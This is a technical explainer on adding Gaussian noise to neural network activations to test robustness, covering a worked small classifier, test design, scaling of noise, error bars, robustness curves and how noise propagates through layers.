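# Gaussian noise in neural network activations as a robustness test and as an attack

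## Activations, noise and two meanings of robustness

A neural network processes an input, such as an image, through a series of layers to produce an output. The numbers each layer produces are its activations. In a noise injection test, someone adds random numbers to a chosen share of the activations while a trained network runs, then measures how much its accuracy falls. A larger fall means the network is more sensitive to the noise, and repeating the test at different layers shows which are most sensitive. A failing chip can disturb activations in much the same way, and so can a person who wants the network to fail, so noise injection is a possible attack as well as a test.

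"Robust" has two meanings in these results. It can mean that random disturbances rarely change a network's answers, or that no small disturbance can change them, even one chosen to do so. Image classifiers often handle random disturbances well but do badly against small, deliberately chosen ones.

### One input through a small classifier

Our example is a three-layer classifier that sorts its inputs into cats, dogs and birds. Each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Real networks have thousands of elements per layer, but this one is small enough to check every figure by hand. Layers 1 and 2 replace any negative result with zero, a common step called the rectified linear unit (ReLU).

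| Layer | What it computes | Result for the input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ = x₁ + x₂; a₂ = x₁ − x₂; a₃ = x₂ | 3; −1, which becomes 0; 2 |
| 2 | b₁ = a₁ + a₂ − a₃; b₂ = 2a₂ + a₃ | 1; 2 |
| 3 | cat = b₁ + 2b₂; dog = 2b₁ + 0.5b₂; bird = −b₁ + b₂ | 5; 3; 1 |

The activations of layer 1 form the vector (3, 0, 2), and those of layer 2 form the vector (1, 2). The last layer produces class scores, also called logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Here it predicts cat, which scores 5, while dog scores 3. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up, which is 2 in this case. The prediction flips when the margin reaches zero.

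Whether a disturbance can reduce that margin to zero depends on how fast the margin changes with the activations. For small changes, the margin falls by 1 per unit increase in a₁, and rises by 2 per unit increase in a₂ and by 2.5 per unit increase in a₃. The vector of these rates, (−1, 2, 2.5), is the margin gradient g at layer 1. The rate for a₂ is sizeable even though a₂ is zero on this input.

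The gradient also gives an estimate of how far away the nearest error lies. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, treat the scores as if they changed in straight lines around the current point. The shortest disturbance that produces a tie between two classes then has length

distance ≈ margin ÷ ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient: the square root of the sum of its squared elements. At layer 1 that length is √(1 + 4 + 6.25), or 3.35, and the distance is 2 ÷ 3.35, or about 0.60. Elsayed and colleagues call the distance itself a margin and the score gap an output margin, so the word needs watching when one moves between papers.

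The straight-line assumption happens to hold exactly at layer 1 in the example, but it fails at the input. There, the same formula puts the nearest tie 1.11 away. On the way to that point, x₁ overtakes x₂, which switches on the second unit of layer 1 and changes the slopes. At the predicted tie, the cat score still leads by 1.08.

The Jacobian describes how every output changes with the activations, whereas a margin gradient covers only the gap between two scores. It is a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each activation, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that activation. In the example, the Jacobian from layer 1 to the scores has the rows (1, 5, 1) for cat, (2, 3, −1.5) for dog and (−1, 1, 2) for bird. Subtracting the dog row from the cat row gives the margin gradient. Both the Jacobian and the margin gradient are local, meaning that they may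 differ for another input, which can switch on different units.

### Gaussian noise and how long it is

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers that follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. When its mean is zero, it raises a value as often as it lowers it, and the standard deviation σ sets its size. About 68% of draws fall within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ. In the simplest kind of test, each disturbed element gets an independent draw with the same σ.

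A noise vector with n elements has a length of about σ√n. Each squared element averages σ², so the squares add up to roughly nσ², and the length is the square root of that sum. The approximation is very good for wide layers, because unusually large and small draws offset one another in the sum. The length typically differs from σ√n by only about 0.7σ, however large n is. With 4,096 activations and σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of 6.4, give or take 0.07.

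Each element of the noise is most likely to be close to zero, but the whole vector almost never is. The noisy activations lie in a thin shell at distance σ√n from the clean ones. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the noise reaches only about σ, no matter how many elements there are.

As long as the straight-line approximation holds, only the component of the noise along the margin gradient g changes the margin. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each activation then shifts the margin by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖. In layer 1, ‖g‖ is 3.35, so noise of σ = 0.2 on all three activations gives a standard deviation of 0.2 × 3.35, or 0.67. The margin of 2 is about three standard deviations from zero, so the prediction flips in roughly one run out of 700.

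The Jacobian gives the corresponding figure for all outputs at once. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, derive it for small noise on a network's input. Each output changes by a sum of terms, one per disturbed element, each of them a Jacobian entry times a noise draw. Squaring the sum produces cross terms between different draws, which average to zero because the draws are independent. What remains is

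expected squared change in the output ≈ σ² × ‖J‖²_F

where ‖J‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm, is just the sum of all the squared entries of the Jacobian. In the example it comes to 48.25, so noise of σ = 0.1 at layer 1 moves the three scores by about 0.7 in total length. Novak and colleagues describe this as average-case sensitivity. They found that it varies a good deal with location: trained networks were much more stable close to their training data than away from it.

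*Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the same norm to a language model. It takes the Jacobian of the next-word probabilities with respect to the model's hidden state, the activation vector just before the output. When the norm is large, small changes in the hidden state can shift the probabilities a lot. Whether the top word changes also depends on the margin.

### How often errors occur, and how near the closest one lies

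Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, which contains every point the classifier gets wrong. Robustness to random disturbance is the probability that a randomly disturbed point falls outside the error set. Worst-case robustness, which they call adversarial robustness, is the probability that a clean point has no error within a distance ε. The first depends on how much of the surrounding space is in the error set, while the second depends only on the distance to the nearest error. A single error within ε is therefore enough for a point to fail the worst-case test.

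Their definitions concern inputs such as images, but they also apply to activations if one treats the layers after the point where noise is added as a classifier whose input is the activation vector.

Suppose the decision boundary is flat near a clean activation vector. The shortest worst-case perturbation that causes an error moves the vector straight to the boundary, so its length equals the distance between them. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of n dimensions instead moves the vector a distance of about σ√n in a random direction. When n is in the thousands, nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary, and only the small component towards it, typically about σ, can cause an error. The error rate is the fraction of noise samples that move the vector across the boundary.

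The two measurements can differ greatly for the same decision boundary. Ford and colleagues give an example for a point with 3,072 elements, where noise of length 5.54 causes an error only 1% of the time but the nearest error is 0.23 away. A tester who reported only the noise result would be right that the classifier withstands most disturbances of that length, but would mislead anyone who took the result to cover deliberate ones.

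Papers also measure random robustness differently. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure how far one must move in a random direction before the label changes, rather than how often random noise changes it. They define the worst-case perturbation as the shortest vector in any direction that changes the label. Between the two they place a semi-random perturbation, the shortest vector within a randomly chosen subspace that changes the label. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box and estimate an upper bound on its mean squared error that holds with high probability for a given amount of input noise. Converting between these measures requires an assumption about the shape of the decision boundary.

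### Inputs, weights or activations

Noise can enter a network through the input, the weights (the fixed multipliers learned in training) or the activations. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) lists existing methods for each, including randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to raw inputs; NoisyNet, which adds learnable noise to weights so that a learning agent explores more; and dropout, which switches off random activations during training.

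Input noise passes through every layer, so the result describes the network as a whole and can't be used to tell which part amplified the noise. Weight noise is multiplied by the activation that reaches that weight. In the small classifier, a₂ is zero for the input (1, 2), so noise on the weights that multiply a₂ has no effect, while noise on a₂ itself moves the margin by 2 for each unit of noise.

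Activation noise leaves everything before the point of injection unchanged, so any change in the output comes from how the later layers respond. Suppose the noise of σ = 0.2 goes into layer 2 of the example instead of layer 1. Only layer 3 then lies between the noise and the scores, the length of the margin gradient falls from 3.35 to 1.80, and flips become too rare to observe in any practical test. Layer 2 therefore nearly doubles the effect of noise on the margin, which an input test could not have revealed.

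In real networks, such comparisons must be corrected for the scale of each layer's activations. Activations may be around 0.1 in one layer and around 50 in another, so noise with the same σ can severely disrupt the first and barely affect the second. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) makes this point about distances to the decision boundary in hidden layers, and divides each distance by the total variance of the layer's activations before comparing layers or models.

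Testing a layer in isolation can also find errors that no input could produce. The nearest error to the activations (3, 0, 2) is at about (3.18, −0.36, 1.56), but layer 1 can never output a negative number. A hardware fault or someone who can write to the network's memory could still produce that error, so how much it matters depends on which threat the tester has in mind.

### Noise in training, noise as a defence and noise as a test

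Much of the literature on noisy activations concerns training, where noise acts as a regulariser, discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) analyses independent Gaussian noise added to every layer except the last during training. Most of the noise's average effect equals that of an extra penalty in the training objective. With a squared-error objective, each layer contributes half of σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from that layer to the output. Training with noise therefore reduces the quantity that governs average sensitivity to noise. Camuto and colleagues also found larger margins in networks trained this way. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) reports a similar pattern in world models, which are networks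 that predict how a scene will change after an action. The versions trained with Gaussian noise on their observations had lower local sensitivity in every task.

Noise can also stay on after training as a defence against adversarial inputs. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) learns the amount of noise in each layer during training. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to one layer of a small image classifier, freezes the weights up to that layer, and retrains the later weights for ten passes through the data with the noise present.

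That retraining distinguishes a defence from a test. In a test, the weights stay fixed, and the network has usually not adapted to the noise. Good performance from a network trained with noise may therefore be a poor guide to how well an ordinary network would perform at the same σ. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) covers both testing and training with noise. It uses a method called Walking Noise to measure robustness layer by layer, as a guide to running networks on imprecise analog hardware, and it examines how networks learn to tolerate noise during training.

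The noise discussed here is added to a network after training, either to test it or to attack it. *APEX* (2026), which perturbs activations to probe neural networks, is a recent example of such a test. An attacker would add noise in the same way but without the owner's consent, and would have no reason to keep it random if a better-targeted perturbation were available.

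## How a noise injection test is carried out

To run a noise injection test, the tester chooses a layer, a noise fraction p and a noise magnitude σ, then takes each input through these steps:

1. Run the network on the clean input. Record the activations h at the chosen layer and the final answer.
2. Draw a mask m, a vector of zeros and ones in which each element is 1 with probability p.
3. Draw a vector ε of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
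4. Replace the activations with h′ = h + m ⊙ ε. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying element by element, so noise reaches only the elements whose mask value is 1.
5. Run the remaining layers on h′ and score the new answer.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh draws.

The tester then sweeps p and σ over a range of values. One clean run per input is enough, because every noisy run can start from the same h.

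For the input (1, 2), layer 1 of the small classifier gives h = (3, 0, 2). Suppose the mask is (1, 0, 1) and the noise is (0.4, −0.3, −0.5). The mask removes the middle noise value, so h′ = (3.4, 0, 1.5). Layer 2 then outputs (1.9, 1.5), and the scores are 4.9 for cat, 4.55 for dog and −0.4 for bird. The network still predicts cat, but the margin has fallen from 2 to 0.35.

Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, place a noise module after each layer and switch on the ones they need. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, insert the noise with hooks, which are functions that the software calls whenever a part of the network produces its output.

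### Choosing the unit for σ

The simplest choice is to give σ in absolute units, the same units as the activations, but those units are arbitrary. Multiplying the weights of layer 1 in the small classifier by 10 and dividing those of layer 2 by 10 leaves the scores for every input unchanged, but changes the activations for (1, 2) to (30, 0, 20). Noise of σ = 0.2 then shifts the margin by a standard deviation of 0.067 instead of 0.67, so an absolute σ makes the rescaled network look ten times as robust.

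Training can also reduce the effect of added noise by making activations larger. Borras and colleagues trained image classifiers with additive noise and compared ordinary weights with weights held between −1 and 1. One network used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard spread. Its unrestricted weights grew 13 to 51 times as large on average, depending on the layer, which made the activations much larger than the noise.

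The scale of activations also varies within a single network. Most language models are transformers, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector called the residual stream that every layer takes as input and adds to. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the vector's length in the 48-layer model GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. The vector has 1,600 elements, so noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 40 at every layer. If that were half the length of the activations at layer 5, it would be a tenth of their length at layer 41. This ratio matters because each layer rescales the vector to a standard spread before using it.

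The gap can be far wider across a whole network. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), activation lengths often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. If they grow a thousandfold, noise that is 1% as long as the final activations would be ten times as long as the embeddings and would overwhelm them.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. Noise of σ = 2 in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B cut the probe's score to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same noise in the late layers left the score at 1. The experiment added noise only to activations from dishonest answers, so the lower score describes the probe's performance and doesn't show a loss of accuracy on a task.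 Probe scores for two Gemma-2 models stayed at essentially 1 at every depth, so early layers are not always fragile at that σ.

Setting σ relative to the spread of the values being perturbed makes noise levels more comparable across layers. Rakin and colleagues give the noise the same standard deviation as the values it is added to, then multiply it by a coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.1 means 10% noise in any layer. Preble and colleagues compare noise of different shapes, some with correlated elements, and fix the average variance per element so that no shape has an advantage merely because its noise is smaller.

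In language models, a layer's overall spread can still be misleading because a few huge elements may determine it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four such elements among about 40,000 in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. Their values exceed 100 and are at least around 1,000 times the median. If one element of a 4,096-element vector equals 128 and the rest have a spread of 0.1, the spread of the whole vector is 2.0. Noise set to 10% of that spread has σ = 0.2, which is twice the spread of the other elements.

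This distortion occurs mainly in the middle layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the huge values to a few early blocks and finds that a few late blocks cancel them. A tester who scales noise by overall spread would therefore disturb the middle layers most and might conclude that they are the most fragile. Scaling by the median magnitude, or by each element's own spread across many inputs, avoids this problem.

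Many published papers still report σ as an absolute value, which makes results hard to compare. In tests by Fornasiere and colleagues, the largest σ that left simple question answering intact ranged from 0.004 to 0.27 across eight language models.

### Choosing the point of entry

Noise may enter a layer before or after its nonlinearity, such as the ReLU. In the small classifier, a₂ is −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it. If noise of σ = 0.2 enters before the ReLU, a₂ stays at zero unless the draw exceeds five standard deviations. Effectively, only the noise on a₁ and a₃ passes through the ReLU, and the prediction flips in about one run in 10,000. If the same noise enters after the ReLU, it also changes a₂, and the flip rate is the one in 700 calculated earlier. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) reports that trained networks with three hidden layers were also significantly more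 accurate when noise entered before the nonlinearity than after it.

In a transformer, noise can go into the residual stream itself or into the output of a block before it joins the stream. Fornasiere and colleagues add noise with standard deviation σ to the outputs of both the attention and the feed-forward part of every layer, which means 64 injections per token in a model with 32 layers. If the layers only passed the noise along, it would build up to a standard deviation of 8σ on each element of the stream. The σ from such a test is therefore not comparable with the σ from a test that adds noise once.

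Testers add noise to one layer or to all of them, depending on what they want to know. Adding noise to every layer imitates a chip that makes small errors in every calculation. Like input noise, this gives only one figure for the whole network, so Borras and colleagues also inject noise into one layer at a time, changing the layer between experiments. This is why their method has "walking" in its name.

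In a language model, the tester also chooses which tokens to add noise to. Adding it to every token corrupts both the question and the material it asks about. Fornasiere and colleagues add noise to only one sentence in the prompt and not to the question, though later tokens can still pick up the noise when they attend to that sentence. The first token needs care because Heimersheim and Turner found that its vector grows very differently from the others, and they left it out of their averages. If the model writes a long answer, the tester can add noise while the model reads the prompt, while it generates each new token, or both. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces a tool for hardware-fault experiments that lets the tester choose between these stages and separately choose which part of the model to disturb.

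### Choosing the elements

Bernoulli selection picks each of a layer's n elements independently with probability p, so it disturbs pn elements on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). In a layer of 4,096 elements with p = 0.1, the average is about 410 and the standard deviation about 19, so the variation hardly matters. With p = 0.001, the average is about four, and nearly 2% of masks select nothing. Selecting exactly pn elements removes this variation and is better for narrow layers and very small fractions.

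The tester can draw a new mask for every run or keep one mask throughout. Drawing new masks averages the result over the layer and resembles random, temporary faults. A fixed mask resembles a permanent defect in particular components, so the result depends on which elements the mask contains. For example, if the mask contains only one activation in layer 1 of the small classifier and σ = 1, noise on a₁ flips the prediction in about 2% of runs, while noise on a₃ flips it in about 21%. A tester who kept a single mask could report either figure, so fixed-mask tests need to be repeated with many masks. The spread between the results shows whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few elements.

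The tester must also decide whether to keep the noise ε fixed or redraw it for each input. If both the mask and ε stay the same for every input, the test adds a constant offset to the layer and no longer measures the response to random noise.

### Dropout, random spiking and other disturbances

Testers can disturb activations in other ways, but the results are not interchangeable with those from additive noise. The table below gives the root-mean-square change in one selected activation, in a layer whose values run from 0 to 3.

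| Disturbance | New value | Change if h = 2 | Change if h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise, σ = 0.2 | h + ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scaling noise, σ = 0.2 | h(1 + ε) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dropout at rate 0.1 | 0, or h ÷ 0.9 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Random spiking | a uniform draw from 0 to 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Flip of the top bit of an 8-bit whole number | h + 128 | 128 | 128 |

Scaling noise multiplies each activation by a random number close to 1. Camuto and colleagues note that this is equivalent to additive noise whose size is proportional to the activation. Zeros stay at zero however large σ is, and networks can learn to exploit this during training. Borras and colleagues trained networks with scaling noise and batch normalisation, and some layers withstood σ = 10¹⁰ with an accuracy loss of no more than 10 percentage points. The activations had split into two clusters, one near zero and one very large, so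 each element worked like a switch. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) tested an intermediate form whose variance, rather than standard deviation, is proportional to the average activation.

Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability q and divides the rest by 1 − q, which keeps the average unchanged. The standard deviation of the change is |h|√(q/(1 − q)), so dropout also leaves zeros unchanged and disturbs large activations most. It can greatly reduce the accuracy of a network that was trained without it. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) introduced a gentler version for networks that are already trained. It samples a layer's activations a set number of times, with replacement and with probability proportional to their magnitude. It then zeroes the activations that were never drawn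 and divides each of the others by its probability of being kept. With three draws from (3, 0, 2), the 3 is kept with probability 0.94 and the 2 with probability 0.78. This suits a defence, which should reduce accuracy very little. As a test, it would make the network look more robust than it is, because it tends to keep the activations that carry the most signal.

In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) keep each activation with probability p and otherwise replace it with a uniform draw between the layer's smallest and largest values, so p is one minus the noise fraction. They take the range from the data because noise from a fixed range may be too weak to matter in one layer and overwhelming in another, which is also the reason to prefer a relative σ. They designed random spiking for training and use it once,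 after the first convolutional layer. Test accuracy fell when they placed it later, which they attribute partly to fewer remaining layers to absorb the noise. The method would be a poor choice for a language model with massive activations, since a single value of 128 would widen the range from which every replacement in the layer is drawn.

Bit flips imitate hardware faults most directly. *ReaLM* (2025) models transient computational errors as random bit flips, sets their severity through the bit error rate, and places them in the higher bits, where timing errors tend to occur. The size of the change depends on which bit flips. In a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸, so a single flip can change a prediction. Gaussian noise with a reasonable σ does not produce such values, so a network that passes a Gaussian test may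 still fail under bit flips.

### What to measure

Accuracy loss is the most common readout, but it can understate how many predictions change. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right without noise. Noise spoils 60 of those answers, corrects 10 wrong ones, and turns 20 wrong answers into different wrong answers. Accuracy falls by 5 points, from 90% to 85%, although 9% of predictions have changed. The tester can measure the share of changed predictions on any data, because this requires no labels. If the model picks its words at random, two runs without noise may differ, so the tester needs to measure that difference as a baseline. Fornasiere and colleagues avoid this by always taking the most probable next token.

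Both readouts miss damage that doesn't change the answer, but the relative error at a later layer, ‖h′ − h‖ ÷ ‖h‖, shows it. In the run at the start of this section, the prediction never changed, so accuracy loss would have been zero. The relative error was 18% at layer 1, where the noise entered, 46% at layer 2, and 35% in the scores.

Borras and colleagues summarise a sweep by its midpoint noise level, the σ at which accuracy is halfway between its clean value and the accuracy of random guessing. For a ten-class task with 90% clean accuracy, this is the σ that lowers accuracy to 50%. They find it by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to all the measurements, weighted by their uncertainty, which is more stable than picking the nearest data point. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) applies the same measure to networks trained without noise,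 and repeats each measurement on ten networks with different random starting weights. Without such repeats, a result describes one trained network and may not hold for others of the same design.

### How precise the result is

If a network answers N independent inputs with accuracy a, the standard error of that accuracy is

√(a(1 − a)/N)

With a = 0.85 and N = 1,000, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 85% ± 2.2 points. The standard error is largest at a = 0.5. Fornasiere and colleagues use at least 1,000 samples per measurement, which keeps it below 1.6 points for every value of a.

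N counts inputs, not noise draws. Fifty draws on each of 200 inputs produce 10,000 scores, but the draws on one input share its difficulty: an input with a large margin survives nearly all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the same problem for language models that answer each question several times, and the result applies directly to noise draws. With K draws per input,

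squared standard error = (variance between inputs + average variance within an input ÷ K) ÷ N

In an example of Miller's, each input's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance is 1/12 between inputs and 1/6 within them. With 200 inputs and 50 noise draws per input, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. Treating the 10,000 scores as independent would give 0.5 points, about a quarter of the correct figure. Even an unlimited number of draws would only reduce the standard error to 2.0 points, whereas four times as many inputs would halve it.

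The formula assumes that inputs are unrelated. Questions about the same passage are related, and Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Using a fixed mask creates a similar dependence, because the chance effects of that mask influence the result for every input. A test that runs ten thousand inputs with a single mask still samples only one mask.

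Accuracy loss can be estimated more precisely because the clean and noisy runs use the same inputs. The tester can calculate the standard error from the difference on each input. In the example with 60 spoiled and 10 corrected answers, the loss is 5 points with a standard error of 0.8, compared with 1.5 if the two accuracies are treated as separate measurements. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4 on a coding test with 164 questions.

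### Robustness curves

Testing at a range of σ values produces a curve, and Levene and Harris describe in detail how to draw and read one. They scale the input noise by each feature's standard deviation and disturb each numeric feature with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They raise σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they divide an upper bound on the error, set to hold with 95% probability, by the clean error. A height of 2 on the curve therefore means that the near-worst error under random noise is twice the clean error.

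They then fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

f(σ) = d + (A − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d is the lower limit, A the upper limit, b the steepness and c the value of σ at which the curve rises fastest. Unlike the logistic curve, this curve isn't symmetric, and it has completed only 37% of its rise at σ = c. The fits were very close on all five datasets. Levene and Harris also mark the knee, the point of sharpest bend before the steep part, as the end of the range in which error grows slowly.

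On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error bound doubled at σ = 0.46 when a quarter of the pixels received noise and at σ = 0.15 when all of them did. The σ that doubled the bound therefore fell to about a third of its earlier value, whereas it would have fallen to half under a rule based on σ√p alone.

The summary figures need more caution than the curves. For a network that predicts cancer deaths, the knee lies at σ = 0.41, where the error bound is already nearly 18 times the clean error. For the breast cancer data with all features disturbed, the knee lies at zero. Levene and Harris recommend the doubling point for regression and the knee for classification, but the breast cancer task is classification, and a knee at zero gives no usable threshold. They also rank the datasets by an index calculated after stretching every curve to the same height. The cancer deaths network ranks first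 and MNIST last, even though error doubles at σ = 0.05 for the cancer deaths network and at 0.15 for MNIST. The index compares the shapes of the curves and is a poor measure of how much noise a network can take.

Levene and Harris note that their method could apply to other parts of a network. The fine sweep, the random selection and the 95% bound all transfer directly to activations. Scaling by each element's own spread also works, except that a unit that is almost always off has almost no spread and so receives almost no noise. The free upper limit A is unnecessary if the test measures accuracy, since accuracy loss levels off near the clean accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. The smooth shape is less certain to transfer. Fornasiere and colleagues had to repeat part of their sweep in finer steps because accuracy in some language models changed too abruptly between neighbouring values.

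### What another team needs in order to repeat the test

Two tests with the same p and σ can differ in every other respect, so a usable report has to give:

- the exact model and its numerical precision, and its clean accuracy on the inputs used;
- the point of injection, including the layer, its position relative to the nonlinearity, any normalisation and the residual stream, and, for a language model, the tokens and the stage of generation;
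- σ in absolute units together with the typical size of the activations there, how the team measured that size and on which data, so that others can convert between absolute and relative values;
- p, the selection rule, and whether the mask and the noise change between inputs, tokens and layers;
- the numbers of inputs, draws per input, masks and separately trained networks;
- the scoring rule, any random sampling of answers, and how the team calculated the standard errors;
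- the full curve over σ, with the code and random seeds if possible.

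## How injected noise travels through later layers

In the noisy run of the small classifier, the relative error grew from 18% at layer 1 to 46% at layer 2. In large trained networks, it often shrinks. Noise that starts at a tenth of the length of the clean activations (the signal) may be a much smaller fraction of the signal a few layers later. Whether the relative error grows or shrinks depends mainly on whether the layers in between stretch the noise or the signal more.

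### Noise sensitivity

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, combine both effects in one number. They define the noise sensitivity of part of a network, M, at the activation vector x as

ψ(M, x) = average of ‖M(x + η‖x‖) − M(x)‖² ÷ ‖M(x)‖²

Here η is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The formula compares the squared change in the output with the squared length of the clean output. Multiplying η by ‖x‖ makes the noise proportional to the size of the signal.

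If M is a matrix, as it is for one layer without its nonlinearity, the sensitivity has an exact formula. The clean part Mx cancels, so the change in the output is ‖x‖Mη. As with the Jacobian earlier, the cross terms between independent draws average to zero, so the squared length of Mη averages ‖M‖²_F. Therefore

ψ(M, x) = ‖M‖²_F ‖x‖² ÷ ‖Mx‖²

For signals of a given length, the numerator is the same, so the sensitivity is lowest for the signals that the matrix stretches most. The largest stretch is the spectral norm ‖M‖₂, so the minimum of ψ is ‖M‖²_F ÷ ‖M‖²₂, which is the stable rank of M. The stable rank is close to 1 if the matrix stretches one direction far more than the others, and it equals n if the matrix stretches all n directions equally.

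The noise in the definition is about √n times as long as the signal, far longer than a typical test would use. For a matrix, the result scales down exactly to smaller noise. If the noise is a fraction r of the signal's length before the layer, it is typically a fraction r√(ψ/n) of it afterwards, so it shrinks relative to the signal when ψ is less than n. This happens only when the signal lies along directions that the layer stretches more than average. A signal pointing in a random direction would have ψ of about n, because the matrix would stretch it about as much as it stretches noise.

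Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and its matrix stretches one input direction by a factor of 10 and leaves lengths in the other 99 unchanged. Its singular values are then one 10 and ninety-nine 1s. Their squares add up to 199, and dividing by the largest square, 100, gives a stable rank of 1.99.

If a signal of length 1 has random noise of length 0.1 added to it, the noise has a component of about 0.01 along each direction. After the layer, the noise has length √(0.1² + 99 × 0.01²), or about 0.14. A worst-case disturbance that also starts at length 0.1 lies entirely along the strong direction and grows to a length of 1.

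| Direction of the signal | Length of the signal after the layer | Random noise, 10% before the layer | Worst-case disturbance, 10% before the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 1.4% | 10% |
| Weak | 1 | 14% | 100% |

In the first row, the layer shrinks random noise sevenfold but does not reduce the worst-case disturbance. In the second row, random noise grows by 41%, although the matrix and the noise are the same.

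The small classifier is an example of poor alignment. Layer 2 has a squared Frobenius norm of 8 and turns the signal (3, 0, 2) into (1, 2), which gives ψ = 8 × 13 ÷ 5 = 20.8. Noise on all three inputs therefore typically grows by a factor of √(20.8/3), or about 2.6, relative to the signal. This happens because layer 2 subtracts a₃ from a₁, which cancels much of the signal but not the independent noise on the two activations.

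### Cushions and the VGG-19 experiment

Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. If a network suppresses noise, one can compress its layers crudely, because the compression errors behave like Gaussian noise and fade in later layers. Their proof needs a guarantee that noise fades for every training input, and they express this guarantee through quantities called cushions.

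The layer cushion is the largest number μ for which

μ ‖A‖_F ‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖

holds for every training input, where A is the layer's weight matrix and x is the activation vector it receives. The input with the highest noise sensitivity sets the cushion, and that sensitivity equals 1/μ². In the example with 100 dimensions, the cushion is 0.71 if every signal lies along the strong direction, but 0.07 if even one lies along a weak direction.

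Noise is no longer evenly spread across directions once it has passed through a layer, so multiplying the single-layer figures together does not describe a deep network. In the same example, half of the noise's squared length ends up along one output direction. If the next layer stretches that direction, the noise grows more than fresh Gaussian noise would. The interlayer cushion therefore replaces A with the Jacobian of the map from layer i to layer j, evaluated at the clean activations. This Jacobian describes how small noise propagates when it does not switch any ReLU on or off.

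Arora and colleagues ran their main experiment on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained to 92% validation accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise scaled to 10% of the length of a layer's input, measured the relative error at each later layer, and repeated this for different starting layers. The relative error fell rapidly as the noise moved up the network. Layer cushions were much larger than in a network with random weights, especially from layer 8 upwards. In AlexNet, a second architecture, cushions were smaller after training on randomly shuffled labels than after training on the correct ones. Both AlexNets fitted their training labels perfectly, so the difference suggests that the alignment comes from learning real structure in the data.

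The experiment shows that a network can strongly attenuate injected noise, but VGG-19 is an image classifier from 2014 without residual connections. Transformers differ from it in ways that directly affect how noise travels through the layers.

### Noise that no longer averages to zero

The matrix formula treats positive and negative noise alike, and a ReLU does not. Suppose a unit's clean value before the ReLU is exactly zero. Half of the noise draws make it negative, and the ReLU turns those into zero. The other half pass through. The average output is

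σ ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

even though the clean output is zero and the noise averages zero. For a unit with clean value μ, the average output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The shift falls to 0.08σ when μ is one standard deviation from zero on either side, and to less than 0.01σ at two. Only units close to their threshold contribute much.

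Small shifts can add up faster than random variation. If 100 units at their threshold feed a later unit with weights of 1, that unit's input shifts by 40σ on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8σ. If half of the weights were −1, the shifts would cancel but the variation would remain. Averaging over more noise draws does not remove a shift, because the noise changes the mean itself.

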